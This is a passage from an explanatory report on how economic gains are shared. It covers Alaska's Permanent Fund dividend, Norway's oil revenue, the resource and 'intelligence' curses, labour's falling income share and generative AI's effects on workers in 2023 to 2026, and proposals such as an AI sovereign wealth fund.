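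Money may also fail to replace what people lost. Leibenluft points out that losing a job, income and standing in the community harms people in ways that never having had them does not. Unlike a promise to bring the old job back, a promise of retraining can sound like confirmation that it is gone.

### How exposed places voted

Autor and colleagues report that districts with more exposure to Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans from the party's right wing, often in place of moderate Democrats. Exposed regions in Europe moved towards nationalist parties. The rightward move in American districts began before Donald Trump's first campaign. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi also calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Frey, Berger and Chen found that slower growth in the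 use of robots would also have changed the result in those three states. Both findings can be right because the margins were so small.

It is less clear why the losses turned into votes for the right. One possible reason is how exposed places recovered. Immigrants and young Hispanic workers took the new jobs, while American-born white men without degrees became a smaller share of local workers, about 6% smaller by 2019 for each standard deviation of exposure. Older factory workers' prospects stagnated as their towns changed. Autor and colleagues suggest that this helped to divide politics, but the earnings records they used don't include workers' political views.

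Compensation may have softened the political reaction to job losses where workers received it. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that job losses from foreign competition reduced the sitting president's vote between 2000 and 2004 more than other job losses did, and that the effect was smaller where the government had approved more workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Areas with more approvals may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions to file the applications.

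Exposed areas later got tariffs instead. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the places they protected, but that residents there became more likely to vote for Trump.

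## Oil money in Alaska and Norway: sharing wealth through ownership

Factory workers who lost their jobs to imports had to ask the government for compensation afterwards, whereas people who already own part of whatever produces the gains don't have to ask for a share. Few households own many shares, but a government can hold assets for everyone and either pay out the returns as cash or spend them on services. Alaska and Norway have done this with oil money for decades. In both places, income reaches households without passing through wages, so it can grow even when labour's share of income falls.

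### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1969 Alaska sold drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, on its northern coast, for $900 million. The state spent the money on infrastructure and social programmes, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the state's oil savings. A new pipeline would soon bring in far more money, and many Alaskans wanted to save some of it. In 1976 they voted by about two to one for a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal (the money paid in) but can't spend it without another amendment.

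The amendment did not promise anyone a payment, and the legislature created the dividend by ordinary law in 1980. The first version gave every adult $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 because it treated newer residents unequally. That June, Alaska began paying every eligible resident, including children, the same $1,000.

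Alaska law sets the dividend by a formula. The fund's managers take 21% of its net income over the past five years, and the state divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of five years, 21% of the $20 billion total would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, shared among 600,000 people, would be $3,500 each. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that dividends ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and that they totaled $31.3 billion by 2024.

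An equal payment helps households with little property the most. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, cites federal survey data for 2024 on income from interest, dividends, rent and other property. The middle fifth of American households averaged about $1,300 of this income, and the top fifth about $10,200. The latest Alaskan payment was $1,200 a person, or $4,800 for a family of four. But Alaskans can't sell their claim or leave it to heirs, and they lose it if they move out of the state.

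### Did people stop working?

Economists expect people who receive money without working for it to work a little less. Jones and Marinescu (2022) tested this across Alaska in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. Nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, so they could not compare recipients with other Alaskans. Instead, they built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, that resembled Alaska in employment, industries and population between 1977 and 1981. They compared the real and synthetic states up to 2014.

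Alaska's employment rate was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than synthetic Alaska's, which is effectively no difference. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, a rise of 17%, and the increase was largest among married women. Some people probably cut their hours, though part-time jobs may also have drawn in people who otherwise would not have worked.

The average family received about $3,900 a year. Studies of lottery winners imply that payments of this size would by themselves lower the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the money in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. Jones and Marinescu estimate that this adds about 1 point, leaving an expected fall of 0.7 points. Their measured effect has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so it rules out a collapse in employment but not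 a modest fall. The payments were also too small to show much about the effect of giving people enough to live on.

### The cut of 2016 and the yearly contest

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left Alaska with a large budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature set aside the $1.362 billion that the formula required for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each Alaskan received $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the formula to send money to residents automatically, and that the governor could not veto the transfer.

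The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution bars the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators to choose their priorities each year. The court held that the amendment lifted this ban only for money going into the fund, not for income coming out. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

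In 2018 legislators agreed to use the fund's income for public services as well as dividends. The law now limits yearly withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Legislature passes landmark bill spending Permanent Fund* (2018) reports that the bill passed quickly because it did not set how much should go to dividends. Dividends made up about 37% of that year's withdrawal, according to Anchorage Daily News' *The Alaska Legislature is poised to change the way the Permanent Fund* (2018). The fund now supplies about two thirds of the state's revenue, so dividends compete with schools, roads and health care for money.

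The table compares cost estimates for the 2026 dividend, taken from Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*, with that year's withdrawal of about $4 billion.

| Dividend per person | Who proposed it | Cost | Share of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,650 (the formula) | Governor Mike Dunleavy | $2.4 billion | 60% |
| $1,500 | House | $992 million | 25% |
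| $1,000 | Senate | $674 million | 17% |

The governor's version would have used more than half of the state's budget reserve. In the House, three Republicans joined the majority to remove a dividend of about $3,800 that relied on the same savings. One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the numbers had to match, while the Republican leader, DeLena Johnson, predicted that the House's $1,500 dividend would fall further. KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) also quotes Zack Fields, a Democrat, who wanted money for schools with 30 children in a kindergarten class. The final budget had a $1,000 dividend, $144 million more for education and a one-off $200 for energy bills, added because war in Iran had raised oil prices. The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026) put the number of recipients at nearly 600,000.

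Keithley argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government falls hardest on middle- and lower-income families. Paying $1,200 per person instead of $3,650 costs a family of four $9,800, which is 16% of an income of $60,000 but 3% of an income of $300,000. An income tax that raised the same money would take more from the richer family, but Alaska has no state income tax. Poorer families also rely more on public schools and health care, so the effect on them depends on what the state does with the money it keeps.

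Alaska's experience suggests that a universal payment is hard to abolish but easy to shrink. The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, whereas Trade Adjustment Assistance, which served far fewer people, closed to new applicants in 2022. Cutting the dividend has also hurt politicians at the polls. In November 2018 several legislators who had backed spending the fund's income on government lost their seats, and Dunleavy replaced Walker as governor after promising to return to the dividend formula. Yet he could not restore the formula in 2025 or 2026. Consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982, so the latest payment buys about a third of what the first one did.

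The principal is safer because legislators can't spend it without voters' approval, but inflation can still erode it. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) values the whole fund at $91.9 billion in June 2026 and reports that legislators did not approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have kept the principal in line with prices that year.

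### Norway's tax, stakes and spending rule

Norway's government takes most of the profit from the country's oil and gas and pays its citizens no dividend. Oil companies pay the ordinary 22% company tax and a special tax of 71.8% on what remains. On a profit of 100 kroner, a company pays 22 in company tax and 56 in special tax, a combined rate of 78%. That rate has not changed since 1992, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

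Companies keep investing at this tax rate because they can deduct their costs. Since 2022 the special tax has worked on cash flow, so companies deduct investments when they make them instead of over many years. Under a 50% tax of this kind, the state in effect pays half the cost of a project and takes half the income, so a project that would earn 10% without the tax still earns 10%.

The state is also an owner. It holds direct stakes in oil and gas fields, pays its share of their costs and receives its share of their income, and it owns most of the oil company Equinor. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* gives the income that the government expected for 2026 when it drew up its budget:

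| Source | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on oil companies | 291.5 | 56% |
| Direct stakes in fields | 193.0 | 37% |
| Equinor dividend | 25.8 | 5% |
| Environmental taxes and fees | 11.0 | 2% |
| Total | 521.3 | 100% |

Norway's oil income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad so that oil money doesn't push up prices and wages at home. Under a 2001 rule, governments should spend no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3% a year. The rule is a political agreement that parliament could drop, but governments have largely kept to it. The Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* proposed spending 579.4 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund. That was 26.8% of the government's expenditure and about 100,000 kroner (roughly $10,000) for each resident.

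Norwegians receive this money as health care, education, pensions and lower taxes. Services are worth most to people who fall ill or have children, while a dividend gives everyone the same amount and lets them choose how to use it. Norway also avoids Alaska's yearly argument over the size of the dividend, because its oil money is mixed with other revenue in the ordinary budget. Neither a dividend nor free hospital care counts as pay, so comparisons of median pay with productivity leave out both.

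### The resource curse

Many countries with oil have done much worse than Norway. *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1995) found that countries whose exports relied most on natural resources around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The resource curse also affects politics. A government that relies on taxes needs productive citizens and some degree of consent from them. Political scientists call a government that relies on oil revenue instead a rentier state. It can buy support with subsidies and pay for police to control everyone else. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

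Countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways, so comparing them can mislead. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the damage comes from a government's access to the money.

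Brazil is a cleaner test, because its municipalities received royalties according to where offshore fields happened to lie. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) found that municipalities with more oil money reported spending much more on housing, schools and other services, but residents saw little improvement. Institutions also seem to matter. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) found that resources slowed growth in countries with weak institutions and did little or no harm where institutions were strong.

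### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) extend this argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments and companies now invest in people's schooling, health and security partly because they need their work. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies and data centres, and educating its citizens would no longer make it richer. They argue that the incentive to look after ordinary people would then fade, as it has in some oil states, even if officials became no crueller.

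Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people in part because they can't run without them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in each role, people lose influence even if no AI system seizes power, and a loss in one area weakens them in the others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI could lobby for laws that suit them, while workers who could no longer strike would have less bargaining power.

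Alaska already has a mild form of the problem that arises when a government doesn't need its residents' taxes. Someone who moves there to work pays the state little tax but receives a dividend and may need school places for their children, so the government gains little from a larger workforce. Alaska has still remained a democracy, and in 2026 its legislators put more money into schools because voters wanted it, so votes can protect services in such a state. But Alaskans also have leverage besides their votes, because they still run the schools, police and oil fields and can move to another state.

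Norway is the most encouraging case for people who worry about AI revenue, though it had unusual advantages. When oil companies found its first large field in 1969, Norway already had a long-established parliament, a capable civil service and strong unions. Most rich countries where AI is spreading also have working democracies, so their starting position is closer to Norway's than to that of a new state ruled by a small elite.

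But oil never replaced Norwegians' work outside the oil fields. The fund pays for about a quarter of government spending, and much of the rest comes from taxes on workers and what they buy. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large windfall while the state still depends on its citizens, but not whether they would survive if most people's work lost its value. Drago and Laine's argument is also weaker if AI replaces only some workers, because governments would still need taxes from the rest.

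The analogy is also weak because AI is easier to move than an oil field. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because a company that wants Norwegian oil has to drill in Norwegian waters. An AI company can train a model in one country, run it in a second and report the profit in a third. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large companies of only 15%. Data centres are harder to move once built, but companies can put the next one elsewhere. Many countries use AI but have no leading developer, so they may have even less to tax.

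If AI companies can move their profits to other countries, a rentier state is less likely because the government would not collect much rent. Norway's remedy would also be harder to copy, and the gains could stay with shareholders. Competition could instead pass the gains on to customers, as Nordhaus found for most past innovations, and then a high tax on AI profits would raise little even if the profits could not move.

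A company can reduce its tax bill by reporting its profit in another country, but a government that owns shares receives the same dividend wherever the profit is reported. This is one reason some American politicians have proposed an AI wealth fund. Norway took its stakes early, when it could make them a condition of access to its oil fields. A government that waits until AI companies are valuable would have to buy the shares, obtain them through a tax on the companies or take them by law.

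## Generative AI, 2023–2026: who has gained so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI, software that writes text and code or makes images on request, soon spread through office work. Americans receive no general dividend from AI companies' profits, so a household gains only if its pay rises, its money buys more, or it already owns shares.

### Two record lows

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the labour share of nonfarm business output as 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The previous low was 52.8%, in the second quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of everything earned in the economy, in the third quarter. On current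 trends, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income.

The two figures differ because they measure different things. The first covers only businesses outside farming, though newspapers often call it a share of GDP. It leaves out government, non-profits and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and it counts part of what the self-employed earn as pay. The second covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay as labour income. A self-employed plumber's earnings therefore raise labour's share in the first series and lower it in the second.

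Both series have moved in roughly the same direction. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech at Yale that measurement problems explain some of the decline but that the downward trend remains after adjusting for them, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts workers' share of business-sector output at 63.9% in early 2000. If workers still received that share of today's output, average pay would be about 21% higher. But a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so roughly seven points of the eleven-point fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT existed. The causes of that earlier fall include trade and employers' growing bargaining power.

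### Productivity, pay and profits in 2026

Quarterly productivity figures are noisy. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported the first estimate, an annual rate of 3.6%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised to 4.9% five weeks later. Changes over a full year are steadier, and the table gives them for two groups of businesses. The bureau does not state corporations' hourly pay growth in its summary, but the other corporate figures imply it.

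| Change over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Nonfarm businesses | Nonfinancial corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Hourly pay and benefits | 4.2% | about 4.2% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices | 0.7% | about 0.7% |
| Labour cost per unit of output | 1.8% | −0.8% |
| Profit per unit of output | – | 18.7% |

Hourly pay rose by about the same amount in both columns, although corporations' productivity grew twice as fast. That can happen because a company pays roughly what other employers pay for similar staff. In a competitive market, though, its lower labour costs would lead to lower prices. Instead, profit per unit rose by almost a fifth, so corporations passed on little of the saving to workers or customers over this year.

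Real pay grew slowly in large part because consumer prices rose by about 3.5%, offsetting most of the 4.2% raise. If prices had risen by 2%, the Federal Reserve's target, the same raise would have been worth about 2.2%, close to the growth in productivity. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, expects both workers and businesses to gain if inflation cools while productivity keeps growing. The 2.2% estimate is slightly generous to employers, since they might have offered smaller raises if inflation had been lower.

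These pay figures are averages, so they are weak evidence about the median worker. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) found real weekly earnings essentially unchanged over the first half of the year, after three months of declines and a strong June.

Profits, by contrast, have grown quickly for years. The economist Dean Baker calculates in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026) that after-tax profits reached 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000. He puts the rise since 2000 at $2.1 trillion a year, or $15,400 per household. Starting from 2000 makes the rise look bigger than most other starting points would, because profits were unusually low at the end of the dot-com boom. The rise since late 2024 is less open to this objection.

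### How much of this is AI?

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks most of the productivity gains came before the AI boom. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and heavy capital spending. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace much the same, and added that people who found better jobs after the pandemic have stayed in them and become better at them.

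Official data are consistent with this view. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth is therefore close to its post-war average, and this cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released.

Profits by industry also point to several causes. Baker finds that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, both of which the AI boom has helped. But they also rose by 292% in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels. The whole economy grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation.

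Higher oil prices probably explain part of the fall in labour's share from 53.7% to 52.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and may explain more of it than AI does. An oil company that sells the same number of barrels at a higher price earns more without hiring anyone, so labour's share falls. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that profits rose by $74.4 billion in the first quarter and $400.9 billion in the second. In the second quarter, GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in money terms but only 1.5% after inflation, so price rises accounted for most of the increase.

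Spending on AI equipment has also done less for American pay than its size suggests. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer. An imported server counts as investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing directly to GDP, and the wages for building it go to workers abroad. Americans do build and wire the data centres, and one Chicago manager told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without them.

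Daco expects the largest firms to capture the first gains from AI, as they did from software in the 1990s, before cheaper software spread and wages followed. He sees no guarantee that this will happen again, and no reason why labour's share should stop falling at 50%. Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already squeezing pay. National figures can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened at the same time, so studies that follow particular workers provide better evidence.

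### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked employment by age using monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% in the most exposed occupations, while employment of older people in the same occupations grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20%.

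Those falls might only reflect a few bad years at the firms employing such people. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. Young workers' employment still fell by 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. An update in November 2025 raised the figure to 16%. If a firm's young staff in the least exposed jobs grew by 5%, for example, a 16% relative fall means its young staff in the most exposed jobs shrank by about 12%. Pay hardly changed, and the job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. They were small or absent where people use it to help them do the task.

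Their explanation for the age pattern is that language models reproduce what people learn from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job, while experienced staff also know things nobody wrote down. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar split using online career profiles and job advertisements. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more.

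The main objection concerns timing. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree. Comparing jobs within one firm controls for shocks that affect the whole firm, but not for those that hit junior programmers harder than receptionists. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also entering those occupations at lower rates. This weakens the case for AI as the original cause, but it doesn't explain why the gap between younger and older workers in the same jobs kept widening for years afterwards.

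Barr has followed this research through 2026, and his judgement has shifted only a little. In July he saw little evidence of job losses across the economy, based on a survey of corporate executives and a Federal Reserve study of job advertisements. He also accepted some evidence from economists at the AI company Anthropic that young people were finding it harder to enter certain occupations. In September he still saw no material effect on the labour market, according to Campbell's *Barr* (2026). By November he described displacement as relatively small so far, but pointed to signs that AI was replacing less experienced workers in some sectors. He urged the country to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), though he declined to forecast them. He was worried about speed, because workers find it hard to adjust when change comes quickly.

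A large effect on one group can be a small effect nationally. Suppose one worker in twelve is aged 22 to 25, and a fifth of those work in the most exposed jobs. A 16% fall in that group's employment would remove about 0.3% of all jobs, too few to stand out in the unemployment rate. The loss matters more over time, because firms later draw their experienced staff from today's junior staff. The German factories that installed robots also adjusted by hiring fewer young people.

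#### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Counts of announced layoffs are a much weaker guide. American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, or 20%, according to the Taiwanese news round-up *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). In all of 2025, they blamed AI for 54,836. But the monthly number blamed on AI fell from an average of about 13,300 in January to September 2026 to 1,265 in October.

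The count of job cuts attributed to AI largely reflects which companies made announcements and how they chose to explain them, since AI's ability to replace people did not fall tenfold in a month. An employer that cuts staff because sales are weak has a reason to mention AI, which sounds better to investors. The count also includes plans that companies may not carry out. Even at face value, it is small next to total layoffs and discharges in the United States, which are well over 1.5 million in an ordinary month. But it can also understate AI's effect, because it misses firms that stop hiring graduates without announcing it.

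### From faster work to higher pay

Controlled studies provide strong evidence that generative AI speeds up particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. The least experienced agents improved most, while the best gained little speed and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly. In an experiment with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40%, and the weakest writers benefited most.

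Gains like these could narrow pay gaps if employers rewarded them with higher pay. They could also lower the value of experience, since companies have less reason to pay veterans extra when novices can perform nearly as well. Neither study measured wages in the wider market.

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, because its government records everyone's earnings and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked those records to surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. Some employers encouraged chatbot use and others did not, so the researchers could compare similar workers in both groups before and after ChatGPT's release.

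Users saved about 3% of their working time. Earnings and hours did not change in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1%. A later version of the paper, which looks two years past ChatGPT's release, rules out effects larger than 2%. Only 3% to 7% of users' productivity gains turned into higher earnings. At that rate, someone on $50,000 who saves 3% of their time would earn $45 to $105 more a year.

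Time savings of this size also put a rough limit on how much AI could have raised national productivity by then. If every American worker had saved 3% of their time and turned all of it into output, productivity would have risen once, by about 3%. At its average pace since 2019, productivity rose by about 9% between ChatGPT's release and the third quarter of 2026. The limit is probably higher today, because AI tools have improved greatly since 2024 and now complete long tasks with little supervision. Danish pay may also respond slowly, because unions and employers negotiate much of it in advance.

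The newer tools have gone furthest in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer. The share that the company later had to undo did not rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously careless.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it, sell it and persuade customers to switch, and AI sped up those steps much less than it sped up coding.

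If a company writes twice as much code and sells the same amount of software, its developers' measured activity doubles but there is no new income to share with them. The company can gain immediately only by employing fewer developers, which is one possible explanation for falling employment among young workers. In software, then, part of the gap between work done and pay received exists because customers haven't yet bought the extra output, and stronger bargaining by developers would not close that part.

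Freelancers have fared worse than employees, because they have no employer to absorb the fall in the price of their work. After ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, freelancers whose work text and image generators can imitate lost work and earnings. A strong record did not protect them, and some of the most successful lost the most. Clients presumably gained what the freelancers lost, which is close to what Jackson and Kanik's model predicts for workers whom AI can replace.

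### Cheap AI, shares and electricity bills

#### What free chatbots are worth

Official figures for real pay miss most of the benefit people get from free chatbots. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that benefit in 2025 by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average user wanted $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year across 82 million users. That is many times what AI companies earned from American customers in 2024. This resembles Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep a tiny part of the gains they create.

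For a regular user, an estimated gain of $98 a month is nearly $1,200 a year, while a 0.7% real raise on a $60,000 salary is $420. Such a user may therefore have gained more from the free product than from a year's growth in pay. But the estimate is an average, which a few enthusiasts can raise, and part of the value may come from using the chatbot at work, where the employer also benefits. The gain also isn't cash, so a household can't use it to pay rent.

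The benefit also reaches some people much sooner than others. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high school education. This gap leaves the median worker behind if AI mostly helps the people who use it, but offers some protection if AI mostly replaces them.

Whether AI stays cheap depends on competition. Barr argued in July that a lead in data and computing power tends to grow, particularly since AI now helps develop better AI. In November he reported that competition had kept access fairly broad, and that smaller models might meet most needs of many businesses.

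#### Who owns the gains

Shareholders have gained most visibly, and few households hold many shares. In November, Barr cited the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the richest tenth of households own nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own about 2%. In July, he had put the richest tenth's share at 59%, using a different set of Federal Reserve accounts. That share is lower because those accounts also count the value of traditional company pensions, which makes measured wealth less concentrated.

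If AI added an average of $100 per household to the country's wealth, and the gain were divided in proportion to what people already own, then by the survey's figures a household in the richest tenth would receive about $740 and one in the poorer half $4. The true split would probably be more unequal, because the poorer half hold much of their wealth in their homes. Phillips notes that more working people have bought shares since the pandemic, helped by commission-free apps. But small holdings bring small gains, and someone with $2,000 in an index fund that rises by 20% makes a one-time gain of $400.

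#### Power bills and grid connections

Data centres can cost a household money even if nobody in it uses AI. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of them. According to a forecast that its legislature's research body commissioned in 2024, electricity demand in the state could double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. New power stations and lines would add $14 to $37 a month to the costs of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest supplier. That is $168 to $444 a year, and the upper figure would cancel the $420 raise in the example above.

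The Virginia study found that data centres were paying the full cost of their own supply under existing rates, so households were not subsidising them in 2024. But if lines are built for future demand and the AI companies need less power than they forecast, other customers may have to pay for the unused lines. Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match the power they ask for, which leaves more of that risk with the companies.

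Scarce grid connections can also raise the cost of housing. In west London, data centres along the M4 motorway helped use up local grid capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there heard that they might wait until 2037 for a connection, because the network connected applicants in the order they applied.

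## Proposals to share the gains from AI

In 2026, American politicians and the heads of AI companies began to debate whether the public should own part of the industry. The most ambitious plan would take half the shares of every large AI company, while others rely on gifts of 1% to 5% of the shares. Other proposals would instead change taxes or extend help to people who lose their jobs.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

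US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would create an AI wealth fund, which would hold shares in AI companies and use the returns for the public. The shares would come from a one-time 50% tax that companies pay in stock. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would issue 100 new shares to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

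The tax would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, or AI models that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Nvidia, Tesla, Waymo and Dell among the companies covered. (The headline is wrong, because the payment is $1,000 a year.) A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that part would owe the tax. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI from the search engine that now uses it. Companies that passed $200 million later would also owe the tax. Whenever a company issued more shares, including those given to staff as pay, it would have to issue an equal number to the government.

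Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would pick them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the public's shares and elect as many company directors as those shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at other shareholders' expense. Sanders told reporters that board members could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

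BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the day Sanders introduced the bill, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### What the fund would pay

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values the fund at $7 trillion at current share prices and proposes to pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each of the roughly 345 million US residents. The payout would be about 1.1% of annual US output, which is about $33 trillion.

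Labour's share of business output has fallen by about eleven percentage points since early 2000. Businesses produce roughly three quarters of US output, so the fall equals about 8% of national output a year, nearly eight times the payout. The share has fallen by about four of those points since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a loss equal to nearly three times the payout. Many things besides AI caused the fall, so a fund drawn from AI companies need not make up all of it.

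An equal payment does more for low earners than a higher labour share would. If labour's share of business output rose by one point, from 52.7% to 53.7%, average pay would rise by 1.9%. If everyone's pay rose in proportion, a worker on $30,000 would gain $570, one on $60,000 would gain $1,140, and one on $300,000 would gain $5,700. The fund would pay each of them about $1,000, plus the same amount for each child.

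Raising the money for the payments may be harder than acquiring the shares. Sanders said the payments would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms do not make a profit. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a given class, so the fund could collect $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion in total. That is more than a sixth of the combined after-tax profits of all the country's corporations. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so low dividends would mean low payments.

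Congress would also have to approve the payments. The bill allows legislators to spend 5% of the fund's value each year but does not require them to, and they could fund health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. Alaska's dividend has shrunk under a similar arrangement.

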